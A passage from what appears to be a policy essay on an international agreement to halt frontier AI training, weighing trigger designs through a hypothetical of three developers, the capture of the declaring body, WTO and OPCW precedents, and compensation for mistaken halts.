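If only a finding is available, nobody has to stop until 60 days have passed. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% in those 60 days. Alder then has to stop because it kept a secret, not because its model is dangerous. Birch and Cedar can still build the same capability without breaking any rule.

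The declaration alone requires everyone to stop on day 2. But Cedar gains by ignoring it, and once Birch learns from Cedar's electricity use that Cedar hasn't stopped, Birch has little reason to keep its own chips idle. The declaration also doesn't lead anyone to ask when Alder first knew about the hazard.

The two-step trigger starts as early as a declaration and can deal with both Cedar and Alder. Its weak point is the interval between the first suspicion about Cedar and the finding on day 45. If inspectors noticed the electricity use on day 30, Birch would have to trust for 15 days that the body would act. An order to seal Cedar's chips until Cedar produced its logs would help, because the body could issue it based on the missing records alone.

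If the second evaluator instead discovers on day 16 that the first test was faulty, the chance of a crossing falls to 2% and the halt ends after 14 days. The three developers that obeyed it each lose two weeks for nothing, whereas they would have lost no time under the finding alone. With the two-step trigger, Cedar would still have committed a violation by training through those two weeks, because its duty to halt came from the declaration and did not depend on whether the danger was real.

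### Capture, politics and cost

Companies and governments could try to influence the declaring body. Its experts may hope to work for the developers they judge, and a government whose companies are behind may press for a halt that stops the leader. Publishing the reasons for each declaration would expose some of this. Requiring a second evaluator with no ties to the source party or its rivals would help more, if the parties can find one in such a small field.

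A government that cannot block a declaration can still weaken the body that makes it. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it, so no country can veto one. But the United States blocked the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, which has had too few to hear appeals since December 2019. At the OPCW, opponents of attribution similarly tried to weaken the body through its budget. An AI agreement could appoint reserve experts in advance and set several years' funding at the start, although a large contributor could still refuse to pay.

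It is harder to keep technical and political judgements apart. Even if the treaty sets the threshold and the required probability, an expert who knows that a certain result will stop an industry may read an ambiguous test differently.

Because there are so few frontier developers, a declaration may also identify the violator without naming one. Chemical weapons inspectors had the same problem in Syria. Only the government and its allies flew helicopters there, so concluding that a chlorine cylinder fell from a helicopter would point to them.

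The two bodies may also share evidence. The OPCW's identification team started from the material the Fact-Finding Mission had collected, so anything Syria gave the mission could later support an accusation. A developer would likewise be careful about what it told the declaring body. In line with the case for leniency, the agreement could bar the body that finds violators from using a developer's report against that developer if the report was made promptly. That body could still use chip logs and other independent evidence.

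Birch, which obeyed every rule, loses money in both versions of the example. Suppose a halt costs each developer $50 million a day. The 14-day false alarm then costs Birch $700 million, and the full 90 days cost it $4.5 billion. English courts usually require whoever asks for an interim order to promise compensation if the order proves unjustified. No single claimant asks for an AI halt, so the compensation would have to come from a fund that all the parties pay into.

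Fines on Alder and Cedar could help fill the fund, but in many false alarms nobody will have broken a rule. Full compensation would also make a halt attractive to a developer that was losing money or falling behind. Partial compensation, limited to mistaken halts, would avoid most of that problem and give the governments that pay into the fund a reason to finance better tests.
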